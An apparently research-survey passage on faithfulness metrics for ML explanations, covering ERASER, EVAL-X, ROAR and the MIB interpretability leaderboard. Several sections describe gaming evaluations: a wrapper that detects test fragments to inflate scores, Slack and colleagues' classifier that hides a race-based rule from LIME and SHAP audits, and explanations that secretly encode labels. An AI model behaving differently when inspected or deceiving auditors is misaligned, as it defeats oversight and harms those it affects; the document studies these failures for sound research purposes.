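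Picard and colleagues measured how much Deletion and Insertion scores depend on images unlike the training data. Insertion starts from an image made only of filler and restores the most important pixels first, and 80% of its score comes from steps where the image is unlike anything in the training data. In Deletion, most of the score comes from the early steps, where the image is still fairly ordinary. Insertion rankings barely change with the filler, but Picard and colleagues think this is because the metric rewards whichever method gets the image back to normal fastest. They also found that fillers that remove more information produce stranger images, and that this holds even for realistic inpainting. The classifier often confidently predicted some class even when the image was nothing but filler.

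Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The evaluator removes the features that an explanation ranks highest, trains a new model on the altered data, and measures how much worse it does. The new model has seen altered inputs throughout its training, so they no longer surprise it. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) gives a version for single features, used in a benchmark called XAI-Bench. An ordinary removal test estimates a feature's contribution as

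f(x) − f(x without feature i),

and ROAR replaces the second model:

f(x) − f*(x without feature i),

where f* is a model trained without feature i.

The explanation was about f, but ROAR tests f*, which is a different model. Suppose a loan model relies entirely on an applicant's salary and ignores the tax the applicant pays, which closely follows salary. A faithful explanation ranks salary first. When the evaluator removes salary and retrains, the new model learns to use tax and predicts nearly as well as before. Salary's ROAR score is therefore low. The score correctly reflects that tax contains almost the same information as salary, but it is wrong about the original model, which would fail without salary.

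Belaid and colleagues briefly make this objection, writing that retraining "could itself alter the evaluation". *Navigating Disagreement* leaves ROAR out of its common framework, which covers only tests that hold the model fixed. ROAR is still a reasonable way to find which features carry information about the outcome, but a leaderboard can't use it and keep its models frozen, because ROAR requires retraining.

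Agarwal and colleagues faced the same gap between data and model when they built their synthetic dataset. If labels depend on features A and B, but C and D are correlated with them, an accurate model might use C and D. A benchmark with "A and B" as its answer key would then mark a correct explanation wrong. To avoid this, they made all the features independent and proved that the most accurate model on such data has to use the intended ones. They could do this because they controlled how the data was generated, which isn't possible with real loan applications.

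Another solution is to train the model on masked inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this part of its definition of faithfulness. Importance scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of the kinds of input changes used in training. Evaluators can then remove words without giving the model unfamiliar inputs or having to replace it. This works only for models trained this way, so it doesn't help with the models on existing leaderboards.

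OpenAI's small noise mostly avoids strange inputs, but small changes measure how sensitive the model is to each feature, so they favour the gradient over SHAP, as in the linear example. Large changes, such as resetting a feature to its average, can show how much the feature contributed, but they are more likely to create combinations of values that never occur in the data. Picard and colleagues tried to improve this trade-off for images by generating a separate filler for each model, designed so that the layer just before the classifier's output shows no activity. Their filler does better than the existing ones, but using a different filler for each model makes scores harder to compare between models.

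### From leaderboards to toolkits

OpenXAI's boards attracted few entrants, if any. In a copy of the site from January 2026, they list only the six methods they opened with, and the figures for the logistic regressions are still those from the original paper. M4 mainly provides results and open code that other researchers can run, not a standing competition.

Toolkits have largely replaced these leaderboards. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) provides code for eight methods of explaining text classifiers. It includes a gentler form of removal, which blanks out random parts of a word's numerical representation instead of deleting the word. On film reviews, the gradient-based method DeepLIFT scored best for faithfulness overall, while SHAP's explanations came closest to the phrases that people highlighted. A single combined score would have hidden this difference between faithful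 and plausible explanations.

Researchers who use toolkits share code but still choose their own tests. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses two faithfulness metrics from the Quantus library, chosen because they seem to suit tabular data. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) introduces both a method and a controlled benchmark, though it reports that no method wins under all conditions. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) runs LIME and SHAP on many models that fit the same data about equally well. Both methods failed its faithfulness check 6% of the time on house prices, but on wine quality, where the features are correlated, SHAP failed 26% of the time and LIME 20%. Each paper's results may be sound, but together they don't give a ranking because the tests differ.

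Researchers still use the prediction gap now that the leaderboards are no longer active, and they have started to build methods around it. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) presents a squared version of PGI that can be calculated exactly for models made of decision trees, without sampling noise, and a new way to rank features, inspired by the goal of maximising that score. The new ranking generally puts different features on top than SHAP does, yet the two perform about equally well across several faithfulness metrics, so the scores give little reason to prefer either method's answer about which features the model relied on most.

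## Can a removal score rise while the explanation stays the same?

In OpenXAI and M4, everyone explains the same frozen models. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), an older benchmark for text, lets entrants submit their own models, which makes its scores easy to raise without improving any explanation. It combines seven datasets, including film reviews, yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages (BoolQ) and reports of medical trials. In each, people had marked the words or sentences that support the right answer. An entry consists of a classifier and the words it highlights as the basis for each prediction. Some scores compare these highlights with the human markings to test plausibility, and two removal metrics are meant to test faithfulness.

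### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Suppose a classifier predicts a label for a text, and let c be its confidence in that label. The evaluator then deletes the highlighted words and records the confidence r in the same label for the rest of the text. Finally, the evaluator shows the classifier only the highlighted words and records the confidence h. The scores are

comprehensiveness = c − r,

sufficiency = h − c.

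Higher is better for both scores, which follow the definitions that Hsia and colleagues use. DeYoung and colleagues subtract the other way round for sufficiency, so lower sufficiency is better in their tables. In Hsia and colleagues' film review example from earlier, c is 0.7 and r is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The classifier's confidence is 0.8 when it sees only "like acting is great.", so sufficiency is 0.1.

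Adding the two scores gives

(c − r) + (h − c) = h − r.

The full-text confidence c cancels out of the sum, leaving h − r. Since h and r are probabilities, the sum can't exceed 1. It reaches 1 only if the classifier is certain of the label when it sees only the highlights and gives the label zero probability without them. Comprehensiveness can't exceed c and sufficiency can't exceed 1 − c, so sufficiency can't be much above zero when the classifier is very confident.

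For methods that give every word a number, DeYoung and colleagues computed each faithfulness score at five cutoffs, the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and averaged the results. They called their public table a "results board" rather than a leaderboard, did not favour any one metric, and wrote that the best way to measure faithfulness was still an open question.

### Wrapping the classifier

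Both scores depend on how the classifier treats fragments of text, which it does not receive in normal use. Hsia and colleagues built a wrapper that changes the classifier's behaviour only on those fragments.

Hsia and colleagues first trained a detector, a second language model that classifies its input. For film reviews it has five classes: a full review, the highlights for a positive prediction, the highlights for a negative prediction, and what remains after deleting either set of highlights. The training data needed no manual labeling because the team made it by cutting up the ordinary training reviews.

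If the detector classifies the input as a full review, the wrapper passes it to the original classifier and returns the usual prediction and explanation. If the detector classifies it as the highlights for "positive", the wrapper sets the confidence in "positive" to 1. If the detector classifies it as a review without those highlights, the wrapper sets that confidence to 0. In the example, this raises h from 0.8 to 1 and lowers r from 0.4 to 0. Comprehensiveness rises from 0.3 to 0.7, sufficiency rises from 0.1 to 0.3, and their sum reaches the maximum of 1.

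The detector correctly identified 99% of full texts, so the wrapped classifier's predictions hardly changed. On film reviews its F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 92.4 with or without the wrapper, and on the other datasets it fell by at most 1.5 points. These are the faithfulness results for film reviews, with each method highlighting the top 10% of words:

| Highlighting method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum of both scores, original | Sum of both scores, wrapped |
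|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Random highlighting with the wrapper beats every method without it. Attention moves from third place to first on comprehensiveness, although its highlights don't change. The wrapped scores depend heavily on the detector. On BoolQ, LIME's detector was 99.8% accurate and its scores summed to 1.00, while attention's detector was 91.8% accurate and its scores summed to 0.75.

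The random row for film reviews probably contains a mistake. The paper gives exactly the same figures for random highlighting on BoolQ, where they fit better. On film reviews the classifier's average confidence is about 0.99, which limits sufficiency to about 0.01, but the row implies a wrapped sufficiency of 0.12. The conclusion still holds, because a chart of the film review results shows the wrapped classifier's confidence at 3% after the random highlights are removed, so its comprehensiveness must be far above LIME's original 0.38.

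For LIME, the explanation stays the same because the wrapper reuses the one from the original classifier. LIME queries a model with partial texts, so running it directly on the wrapped classifier might set off the detector and produce a different set of words.

### Hiding a biased model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, had already used a similar detector, but to change the explanations. They imagined a company that wants to deploy a biased classifier and expects regulators to inspect it with LIME or SHAP. Both methods test a model on altered inputs, which look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to recognize the altered inputs, then built a classifier that applies a harmless rule to them and the biased rule to real people.

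On data about 6,172 criminal defendants, the biased rule predicted reoffending from race alone. For every defendant in the test data, LIME ranked an irrelevant feature that Slack and colleagues had added as the most important one in the disguised classifier. For one defendant, LIME's weight on race went from −0.42 to 0. The attack worked less well on SHAP, where the disguise displaced race from first place for 84% of defendants with one added feature and 67% with two. The disguise against LIME reproduced the biased predictions perfectly, while the one against SHAP matched them only 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the dataset. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

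Hsia and colleagues raised an explanation's score without changing the explanation. Slack and colleagues used a disguised classifier to make the explanation wrong, a failure that a faithfulness score should catch. Neither paper tests whether comprehensiveness or sufficiency would have exposed that classifier.

### What a benchmark should reward

Hsia and colleagues accept optimising a metric as legitimate, since benchmarks exist to encourage it, but they hold that "concerted efforts to optimize the metric should lead to desired technological improvements". They cite ImageNet, a benchmark for image classifiers, where lowering the error rate took real advances in computer vision. ERASER's faithfulness scores fail this standard because a team can get close to the maximum without producing better explanations.

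One reply is that Hsia and colleagues wrote the wrapper themselves and don't identify any ERASER result that relied on a similar trick. How much this matters depends on how strict the standard for a metric is. In their 2023 preprint, optimising the metric must "necessarily bring about" improvements. Hardly any benchmark would meet that standard, because a team could memorise the answers to any public test set. The published wording, "should lead to", is about what normally happens when people try to score well, and a wrapper built to make a point is weak evidence about that.

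A leaderboard with frozen models would rule out the wrapper, because the wrapper changes the classifier. But freezing the classifier would change ERASER's purpose, which was partly to encourage people to design classifiers that are easier to interpret. A private test set would not stop the wrapper, because its detector also works on new texts.

### EVAL-X and explanations that give away the answer

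Other attacks change only the explanation, so they work even when the model is frozen. Some classifiers have two parts, one that selects words from a text and another that predicts the label from those words alone. When both parts train together, they can develop a code. In Hsia and colleagues' example, the selector outputs a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The predictor can then always tell what the selector decided, but the punctuation doesn't explain anything.

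*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) introduced EVAL-X to catch such codes. The evaluator trains a separate model on correctly labelled texts with random words masked, then tests it on only the selected words. This model has never learned the code, so a full stop gives it little information about whether a review is positive. If its accuracy is much lower than the original classifier's, the explanation was probably a code. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detecting a code.

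They then found two ways to get past it. One uses only the predicted label and some word counts. If the classifier predicts "negative", the method selects the words in the review that are most typical of negative reviews in the training data. On film reviews, where the original classifier was 92.5% accurate, EVAL-X's accuracy depended on how many words the method selected:

| Words selected | EVAL-X accuracy |
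|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% |
| 5 | 77.6% |
| 10 | 83.7% |
| 50 | 91.7% |
| 100 | 92.4% |

EVAL-X therefore detects this method when explanations are very short, but does not detect it once they reach about ten words. The reviews average 774 tokens (words or parts of words).

The other method queries EVAL-X and selects any single word that makes it predict the desired label. EVAL-X's accuracy then matches the original classifier's exactly. Keeping the evaluator secret only partly prevents this, because anyone with the training data can train stand-ins for it. Words chosen by a majority vote of four stand-ins got past the 10% threshold once the explanations reached 50 words.

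The word-count method could produce sensible explanations, such as "boring" and "dull" for a bad review. But any two classifiers that predict "negative" for the same review would get identical explanations, even if one relied on the adjectives and the other on the director's name. EVAL-X checks whether the selected words are evidence for the label, not whether the classifier used them, so it can't detect this difference and tests faithfulness only indirectly.

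### A repair for EVAL-X

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines this problem precisely. An explanation encodes the label if you can learn more about the label from which inputs it selected than from their values. For example, a method might select a patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when it isn't. Neither value helps diagnose pneumonia, but anyone who knows the method can tell from the selection whether pneumonia is likely.

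Puli and colleagues proved that the highest possible EVAL-X score always belongs to an explanation that doesn't encode. Hsia and colleagues' apparently conflicting result uses different scoring. The proof assumes an evaluator that knows the true probabilities and uses log-probability as the score, so the highest score requires the evaluator to be as confident from the selected inputs as from all of them. Hsia and colleagues used accuracy and a related ranking measure with a trained evaluator, which only has to get the labels right.

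The proof also loses its force when explanations have to be short. Puli and colleagues tested this with images made of four patches. The colour on the left determines whether the upper or the lower picture on the right counts, and the label depends on whether that picture shows a dog. An honest explanation selects the colour and the picture that counts. An encoding explanation selects only the picture that counts, which hides the fact that colour determined the choice. Their repaired score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

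STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × (information about the label in the choice of inputs, beyond their values).

| Explanation | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and the picture that counts | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Only the picture that counts (encodes) | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Always the lower picture | −0.61 | −0.61 |

The honest explanation that selects two patches scores highest on both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X, where higher is better. Among explanations limited to one patch, the encoding explanation scores above the honest ones on EVAL-X but below them on STRIPE-X. ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, gave the encoding explanation and the best honest one the same score.

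The repair depends on the choice of α. Puli and colleagues prove that a large enough α scores a non-encoding explanation above an encoding one, but how large it must be can depend on the pair being compared. A large α also magnifies errors in the penalty, which has to be estimated with trained models. Puli and colleagues used α = 20 throughout, which separated the known cases correctly.

Two experiments by Puli and colleagues also suggest that ordinary optimisation can raise scores without improving explanations, even when nobody intends to deceive, though both use artificial data. In one, they tested REAL-X, a method for learning explanations from the same 2021 paper as EVAL-X. When they limited it to one patch, it learned the encoding explanation for every image in the dataset. In the other, they asked the language model Llama 3 to classify short reviews and select all the words it had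 relied on. Some reviews ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives", which changed which adjective described the film. In over 70% of cases, Llama 3 selected the right adjective but left out the sentence that determined it. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) proves that models can also get a perfect score on one test of self-explanations without explaining anything.

### Searching for the best score on a frozen model

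Entrants can also tune explanations directly to the ERASER scores without changing the model. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, asked why, if the score measures quality, anyone would use LIME instead of searching for the explanation with the highest score. Their search tries each word as the most important, keeps the 100 best partial rankings, extends each by another word, and repeats until it has ranked the whole sentence.

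On a frozen classifier of film-review sentences averaging 19 words, the search scored 0.720 on the sum of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for SHAP and 0.006 for a random ranking. The search was also slightly faster than LIME.

Zhou and Shah then checked whether the gain was an artefact of the metric. On another removal metric, the share of words that must go before the prediction flips, the search also came first (25.2%, against 28.1% for LIME). But its importance scores matched the effect of deleting each word on its own less closely than LIME's did (0.438 against 0.527). They also planted words or sentences in the data and trained classifiers that had to rely on them, so they knew what a correct explanation should pick out. The search and LIME both found single planted words every time. With planted sentences, the search did better than LIME when only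 one label had them (0.92 against 0.84) and worse when both did (0.67 against 0.72).

This largely supports Zhou and Shah's conclusion that direct optimisation did little harm. The planted-word tests are the best evidence because they don't score explanations by removal. But the search did only about as well as LIME on them, so its lead on the score it optimised mostly didn't carry over. This evidence suggests that a leaderboard on a frozen model might reward some metric tuning, but the winner would still be a reasonable method.

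*Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) reports that specially built importance maps for images beat published methods on Insertion and Deletion, although people could not interpret them. The maps are therefore implausible to people, but not necessarily unfaithful to the model.

### Other repairs

The highest and lowest scores an explanation can get depend on the model, as in the arithmetic above, so comparing scores between models can be misleading. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) rescales scores to correct for this, which takes considerable computing time. Rescaling probably wouldn't stop the wrapper from raising scores, because the wrapped classifier would give its own highlights nearly the best score available for that classifier.

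*F-Fidelity* (2024) fine-tunes the model so that inputs with missing parts are more familiar to it. These inputs then distort the score less, but, as with ROAR, evaluators no longer test the original model.

Picard and colleagues' warning about the choice of filler applies to other settings too. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) identifies at least three settings to choose for a typical faithfulness metric. A shared leaderboard moves these choices from individual teams to its organisers.

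The original scores remain in use. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still presents comprehensiveness and sufficiency as ways to evaluate faithfulness, but warns that the explanations that do best on another removal metric may do worst on sufficiency.

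## How does the leaderboard for circuits and internal features work?

MIB tests explanations much as ERASER does, but the evaluators overwrite some of the model's activations instead of deleting words from the input, then check whether the model's answer changes. The benchmark has two tracks, each with its own leaderboard. The circuit track ranks methods that find the components and connections responsible for a behaviour. The causal-variable track ranks methods that find where the model stores a particular piece of information, such as which option in a multiple-choice question is correct.

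### Tasks and models

Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that interpretability researchers had studied heavily, Mary-and-John and two-digit arithmetic. They added two little-studied tasks because they worried that working on the same few would lead researchers to tune their methods to a narrow kind of data.

| Task | What the model has to do | Models in the circuit track | Training | Validation | Each test split |
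|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary-and-John | Name the person who receives the object | All four | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | Give the letter of an object's colour, which the question states | Qwen-2.5, Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 110 | 50 | 50 |
| Addition | Add two numbers of up to two digits | Llama-3.1 | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | Subtract one such number from another | Llama-3.1 | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 |
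| ARC, easy | Answer a school science question | Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 |
| ARC, challenge | Answer a harder one | Llama-3.1 | 1,119 | 299 | 586 |

The causal-variable track also uses RAVEL, a set of prompts that ask for a city's continent, country or language.

The table covers twelve pairs of model and task. It leaves out many others because it makes little sense to explain how a model does something it can't do. GPT-2 Small, for example, gets only 6% of the multiple-choice questions right. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 are missing from arithmetic because they write numbers one digit at a time, which makes their answers harder to score.

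The public and private test splits are the same size. The private Mary-and-John set uses new names and objects, so a circuit that works only for familiar names should score lower on it.

### Scoring every connection

Most circuit methods start by scoring every connection in the model. A connection carries the output of one component, such as an attention head, into a later one. Scoring connections instead of whole components allows smaller circuits, because a circuit can keep a head's connection to one later layer and drop the rest.

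The direct approach is to apply activation patching to one connection at a time. For the apple sentence, the circuit track uses the counterfactual "When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave an apple to", where neither Mary nor John is the right answer. Mueller and colleagues left out any method that would have taken more than a week, and report exact patching only for GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 and a small test model.

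Attribution patching estimates the resulting fall in the logit difference from a slope:

score = (a − a′) × ∂m/∂a.

Here a is the connection's value on the normal prompt, a′ is its value on the counterfactual prompt, m is the logit difference, and ∂m/∂a is the slope of m at the point where the connection enters the later component. If a is 0.5, a′ is 0.2 and the slope is 4, the score is 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so replacing a with a′ should lower the logit difference by about 1.2. A negative score means the connection pushes the model away from the right answer. Real activations are long lists of numbers, so the method computes this product for each number and adds up the results.

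The estimate fails when the slope changes between a and a′. Suppose a connection carries the value 1 on the normal prompt and 0 on the counterfactual one. As the value increases from 0 to 0.5, the logit difference rises from −1 to 3, then stays at 3. Swapping in the counterfactual value would lower the logit difference by 4. But attribution patching measures the slope at 1, where the curve is flat, so the connection gets a score of 0.

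Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the slope over several points between a′ and a:

score = (a − a′) × (average of ∂m/∂a between a′ and a).

In the example, the slope is 8 for half the way and 0 for the other half, so the average is 4 and the score is 1 × 4 = 4, which is correct.

The method has two versions for circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) blends the two prompts only at the model's input, where each word becomes a list of numbers, and lets the network compute the rest. The other version blends the activations of one layer at a time. With the five steps that Mueller and colleagues used, the input version needs about five runs, while the layer version needs about 60 for GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers.

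### From scores to faithfulness

The evaluators keep the highest-scoring connections and overwrite all the others with their counterfactual values. They test nine circuit sizes: 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the model's connections. Choosing connections by score alone can produce a circuit with no path from the prompt to the answer. For methods that this hurt badly, Mueller and colleagues instead built the circuit backwards from the output, adding the highest-scoring connection that joined onto it at each step.

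Entrants may also submit circuits made of components or single neurons. A component counts as all of its outgoing connections. In GPT-2 Small, a neuron is one of the 768 numbers that a component outputs, and it counts as 1/768 of that component's outgoing connections.

The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where N is the full model and ∅ is the empty circuit, with every connection overwritten. Suppose the answer to a multiple-choice question is D, and the counterfactual version lists the same options in another order, so that its answer is C. The full model favours D over C by 3, so m(N) = 3. With everything overwritten, the model behaves as if it had read the counterfactual question and favours C by 1, so m(∅) = −1. A circuit that favours D by 2 gets

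f = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 0.75.

The circuit is three quarters of the way from the empty circuit to the full model in how strongly it favours the right answer. A circuit's score, f, is 1 if it favours that answer as strongly as the full model does, and above 1 if it does so more strongly. If this circuit favoured D by 4, f would be 1.25.

### CPR and CMD

A method could look good at one circuit size and bad at another, so MIB combines all the sizes. If C_k is the circuit that keeps a share k of the connections, the two scores are

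CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk,

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk.

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between that curve and the line at 1, and lower is better. In practice, the evaluators measure f at the nine sizes, add the full model, for which f is always 1, and join the points with straight lines. Here is an invented method whose smaller circuits do nothing:

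| Share of connections kept | 10% or less | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness f | 0 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

For CPR, the stretch from 10% to 20% adds 0.1 × 0.375, 20% to 50% adds 0.3 × 1, and 50% to 100% adds 0.5 × 1.125, for a total of 0.9. The same calculation on the bottom row gives a CMD of about 0.3.

Most of the area comes from large circuits. The 50% circuit has a weight of 0.4 in this calculation, while the six circuits that keep 5% or less have a combined weight of about 0.07. Researchers usually want a circuit small enough to study, but a method can score well on MIB even if its small circuits are poor.

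If all nine circuits are useless, f is 0 up to 50% and then rises in a straight line to 1 for the full model, which gives an area of 0.25. The published results match this. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, a random ranking scored 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD. A method with a CPR of 0.25 has therefore done no better than a random ranking.

Mueller and colleagues defined two scores because researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals. Some wanted to find the parts of a model that help it do a task, and others wanted every part that affects the task, including those that make the model worse at it. For example, if three connections add 3, 1 and −2 to the logit difference, and the empty circuit's logit difference is 0, the full model's is 2. A circuit of the two connections with the highest scores keeps 3 and 1 and gets f = 2. A circuit of the two with the largest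 absolute effects keeps 3 and −2 and gets f = 0.5. CPR favours the first circuit because its f is higher, while CMD favours the second because its f is closer to 1. Mueller and colleagues therefore ranked connections in their own baselines by signed score when measuring CPR and by absolute size when measuring CMD. Hanna and colleagues had already warned that signed ranking discards components that matter because of their negative effect.

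The leaderboard has a tab for each metric and shows two averages for each entry. One is the plain mean over model-task pairs. The other first maps each score to a value between 0 and 1, so that one very large score can't dominate the average. For example, a CPR of 1 becomes 0.73 and a CPR of 3.2 becomes 0.96.

### How the baselines did

Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best on average on both metrics, in the version that interpolates between the prompts at the model's input. Circuits made of connections did much better than circuits made of neurons. For example, with plain attribution patching on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, connection circuits had a CMD of 0.03 and neuron circuits had 0.38. When searching for circuits, replacing activations with counterfactual values also worked better than replacing them with averages. Mueller and colleagues expected this because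 the evaluation uses counterfactual values too.

Exact activation patching did not always score best, even though attribution patching only approximates it. On Mary-and-John, exact patching had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5. Part of the reason may be that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples because it is so slow. Exact patching also tests one connection at a time, so when two connections can each compensate for the other, both get a low score.

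The two metrics can rank the same method very differently. UGS learns which connections to keep by trying to match the full model's predictions. On Mary-and-John in GPT-2 Small, its CMD of 0.03 equalled that of the best integrated-gradients version, but its CPR was 0.97, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients. UGS's circuits behaved almost exactly like the model, and a perfect match at every size gives a CPR of about 1. CPR therefore ranks UGS well behind a method whose circuits overshoot the model's behavior.

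Mueller and colleagues specified the circuit of one small model themselves, so they could compare each method's ranking of connections with the true circuit. They measured the probability that a connection inside the circuit ranks above one outside it, which is about 0.5 for guessing. Integrated gradients scored 0.81 in its layer-by-layer version and 0.71 in its entrance version, and plain attribution patching scored 0.73. Exact activation patching scored 0.28, below the random ranking's 0.44. The method with the best faithfulness scores was not the one that best recovered the known circuit, though one small model isn't enough to show whether the circuits with the best faithfulness scores are the right ones.

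### Finding a variable inside the model

The causal-variable track starts from a hypothesis about how a model solves a task, written as a small algorithm with named variables. For addition, the variable is the carried 1. To answer "17+25=", the algorithm adds 7 and 5, writes 2, carries 1 and gets 42. An entrant claims that certain features of the model's activations hold the carried 1.

To test the claim, the evaluators use an interchange intervention, which is activation patching applied to a variable. They pair the sum with a counterfactual one, "30+47=", where nothing is carried. In the algorithm, they set the carried one to 0 and leave everything else alone, and the answer becomes 32. In the language model, they run "17+25=" but replace the chosen features with their values from "30+47=". If the model now answers 32, the claim passes for this pair. The score, interchange intervention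 accuracy, is

accuracy = (pairs where the model and the algorithm give the same answer) / (all pairs).

The evaluators first discard the examples that the model gets wrong without any intervention. The Mary-and-John task uses the error in predicted logit differences instead of accuracy, so a lower score is better on that task.

In the multiple-choice task, a method has to distinguish the position of the right answer from its letter. Suppose the original question labels its options A, B, C and D, with the right answer in fourth place, and the counterfactual question uses E, Z, F and L, with the right answer in third place. The model should now answer C if the features swapped in from the counterfactual question encode the right answer's position, and F if they encode its letter.

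The entrant supplies a featurizer, a function that turns the model's activations at some point in the model into a list of numbers called features, and a second function that turns the features back into activations. The simplest featurizer uses the raw dimensions of the activation vector as features. Others rotate the vector or pass it through an SAE. The entrant also states which features hold the variable and at which words in the prompt to look for them.

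Mueller and colleagues compared five approaches. One swaps the whole vector. Three learn from training examples which features to swap, choosing among the raw dimensions, the principal components (the directions in which the activations vary most) or the features of publicly available SAEs. The fifth, distributed alignment search (DAS), also learns the features themselves, by training a rotation of the vector to maximise the score on training examples. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1, as percentages averaged over the model's layers:

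| Method | Position of the right option | A city's continent | The carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 | 75 | 54 |
| Raw dimensions | 66 | 68 | 47 |
| SAE features | 58 | 64 | 38 |
| Principal components | 53 | 62 | 37 |
| Whole vector | 46 | 53 | 35 |

SAE features scored below raw dimensions in all 16 layer-averaged comparisons in the paper. When each method was scored at its best layer instead, SAE features were occasionally slightly ahead, as on the continent variable in Gemma-2.

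This comparison is fair in one important respect, because the same procedure chose among the raw dimensions and among the SAE features. DAS had an advantage over both because it trained its features on the kind of score that the leaderboard reports. Mueller and colleagues treat it as an upper reference point for methods that build their features without knowing the variable. The result concerns particular public SAEs and variables, and it doesn't show whether one SAE is better than another. SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs alone, is designed to measure that.

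A low score is hard to interpret because the track tests both the entrant's method and the organisers' hypothesis about how the model works. For example, no method found the carried one in Gemma-2, where scores were at chance, and there were only faint signs of it in Llama-3.1. The methods may have missed it, or these models may do addition without carrying a one.

### The 2025 competition

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the inner workings of language models, ran a competition on MIB from May to August 2025. Entrants could submit twice a week and leave out some of the models and tasks (BlackboxNLP, *Shared Task*, 2025).

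Arad and colleagues received eight circuit methods from three teams and two causal-variable methods from one team. Each circuit team's report is titled *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, followed by its own subtitle.

Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined existing methods into three ensembles. Their parallel ensemble gives each connection the average of three scores, one from plain attribution patching and one from each version of integrated gradients. A simple mean worked better than a weighted average, maximum or minimum. Their sequential ensemble uses integrated-gradients scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which connections it can remove. Their hybrid ensemble averages the three parallel scores and the edge-pruning score.

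Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the integrated-gradients scores but changed how a circuit is built from them. (Arad and a co-author, Belinkov, also helped organise the competition.) Because a connection can help on some examples and hurt on others, they recomputed the average scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped connections whose average score kept changing sign. They then reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the most helpful connections and filled the rest by absolute size, a compromise between the rankings that suit CPR and CMD. Finally, they used integer linear programming to search for the best overall combination of connections, instead of building the circuit step by step.

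Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored entire paths from the prompt to the answer instead of single connections. On the Mary-and-John task, their method recovered the circuit that earlier researchers had described.

The teams have only three pairs of model and task in common. These are their private-test scores, with the private-test scores of the baselines from the MIB paper:

| Method | CPR, Mary-and-John, GPT-2 | CPR, Mary-and-John, Qwen | CPR, multiple choice, Qwen | CMD, Mary-and-John, GPT-2 | CMD, Mary-and-John, Qwen | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen |
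|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact activation patching | 2.39 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Integrated gradients (entrance) | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.61 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients (layers) | 1.84 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Edge selection | 1.89 | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
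| Path scoring | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The baseline score of 1.61 is probably in the wrong column of the paper's table. On the public test, the same method scored 1.16 for Qwen-2.5 and 1.64 for Gemma-2, which is the next column, while the other baselines scored almost the same on both tests. If the correct score is about 1.16, the hybrid ensemble has the best CPR on all three pairs, though only narrowly on multiple choice.

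There was little left to gain on CMD. The hybrid averages 0.03 over the three pairs, about the same as the layer-by-layer version of integrated gradients, which Mueller and colleagues had already tested. Arad and colleagues describe the edge-selection entry's CMD as especially strong. On the private test, that entry did better than the entrance version of integrated gradients on three of the nine pairs it covered, tied on four and did worse on two. It was much worse on multiple choice in Llama-3.1, with a CMD of 0.45 against 0.14.

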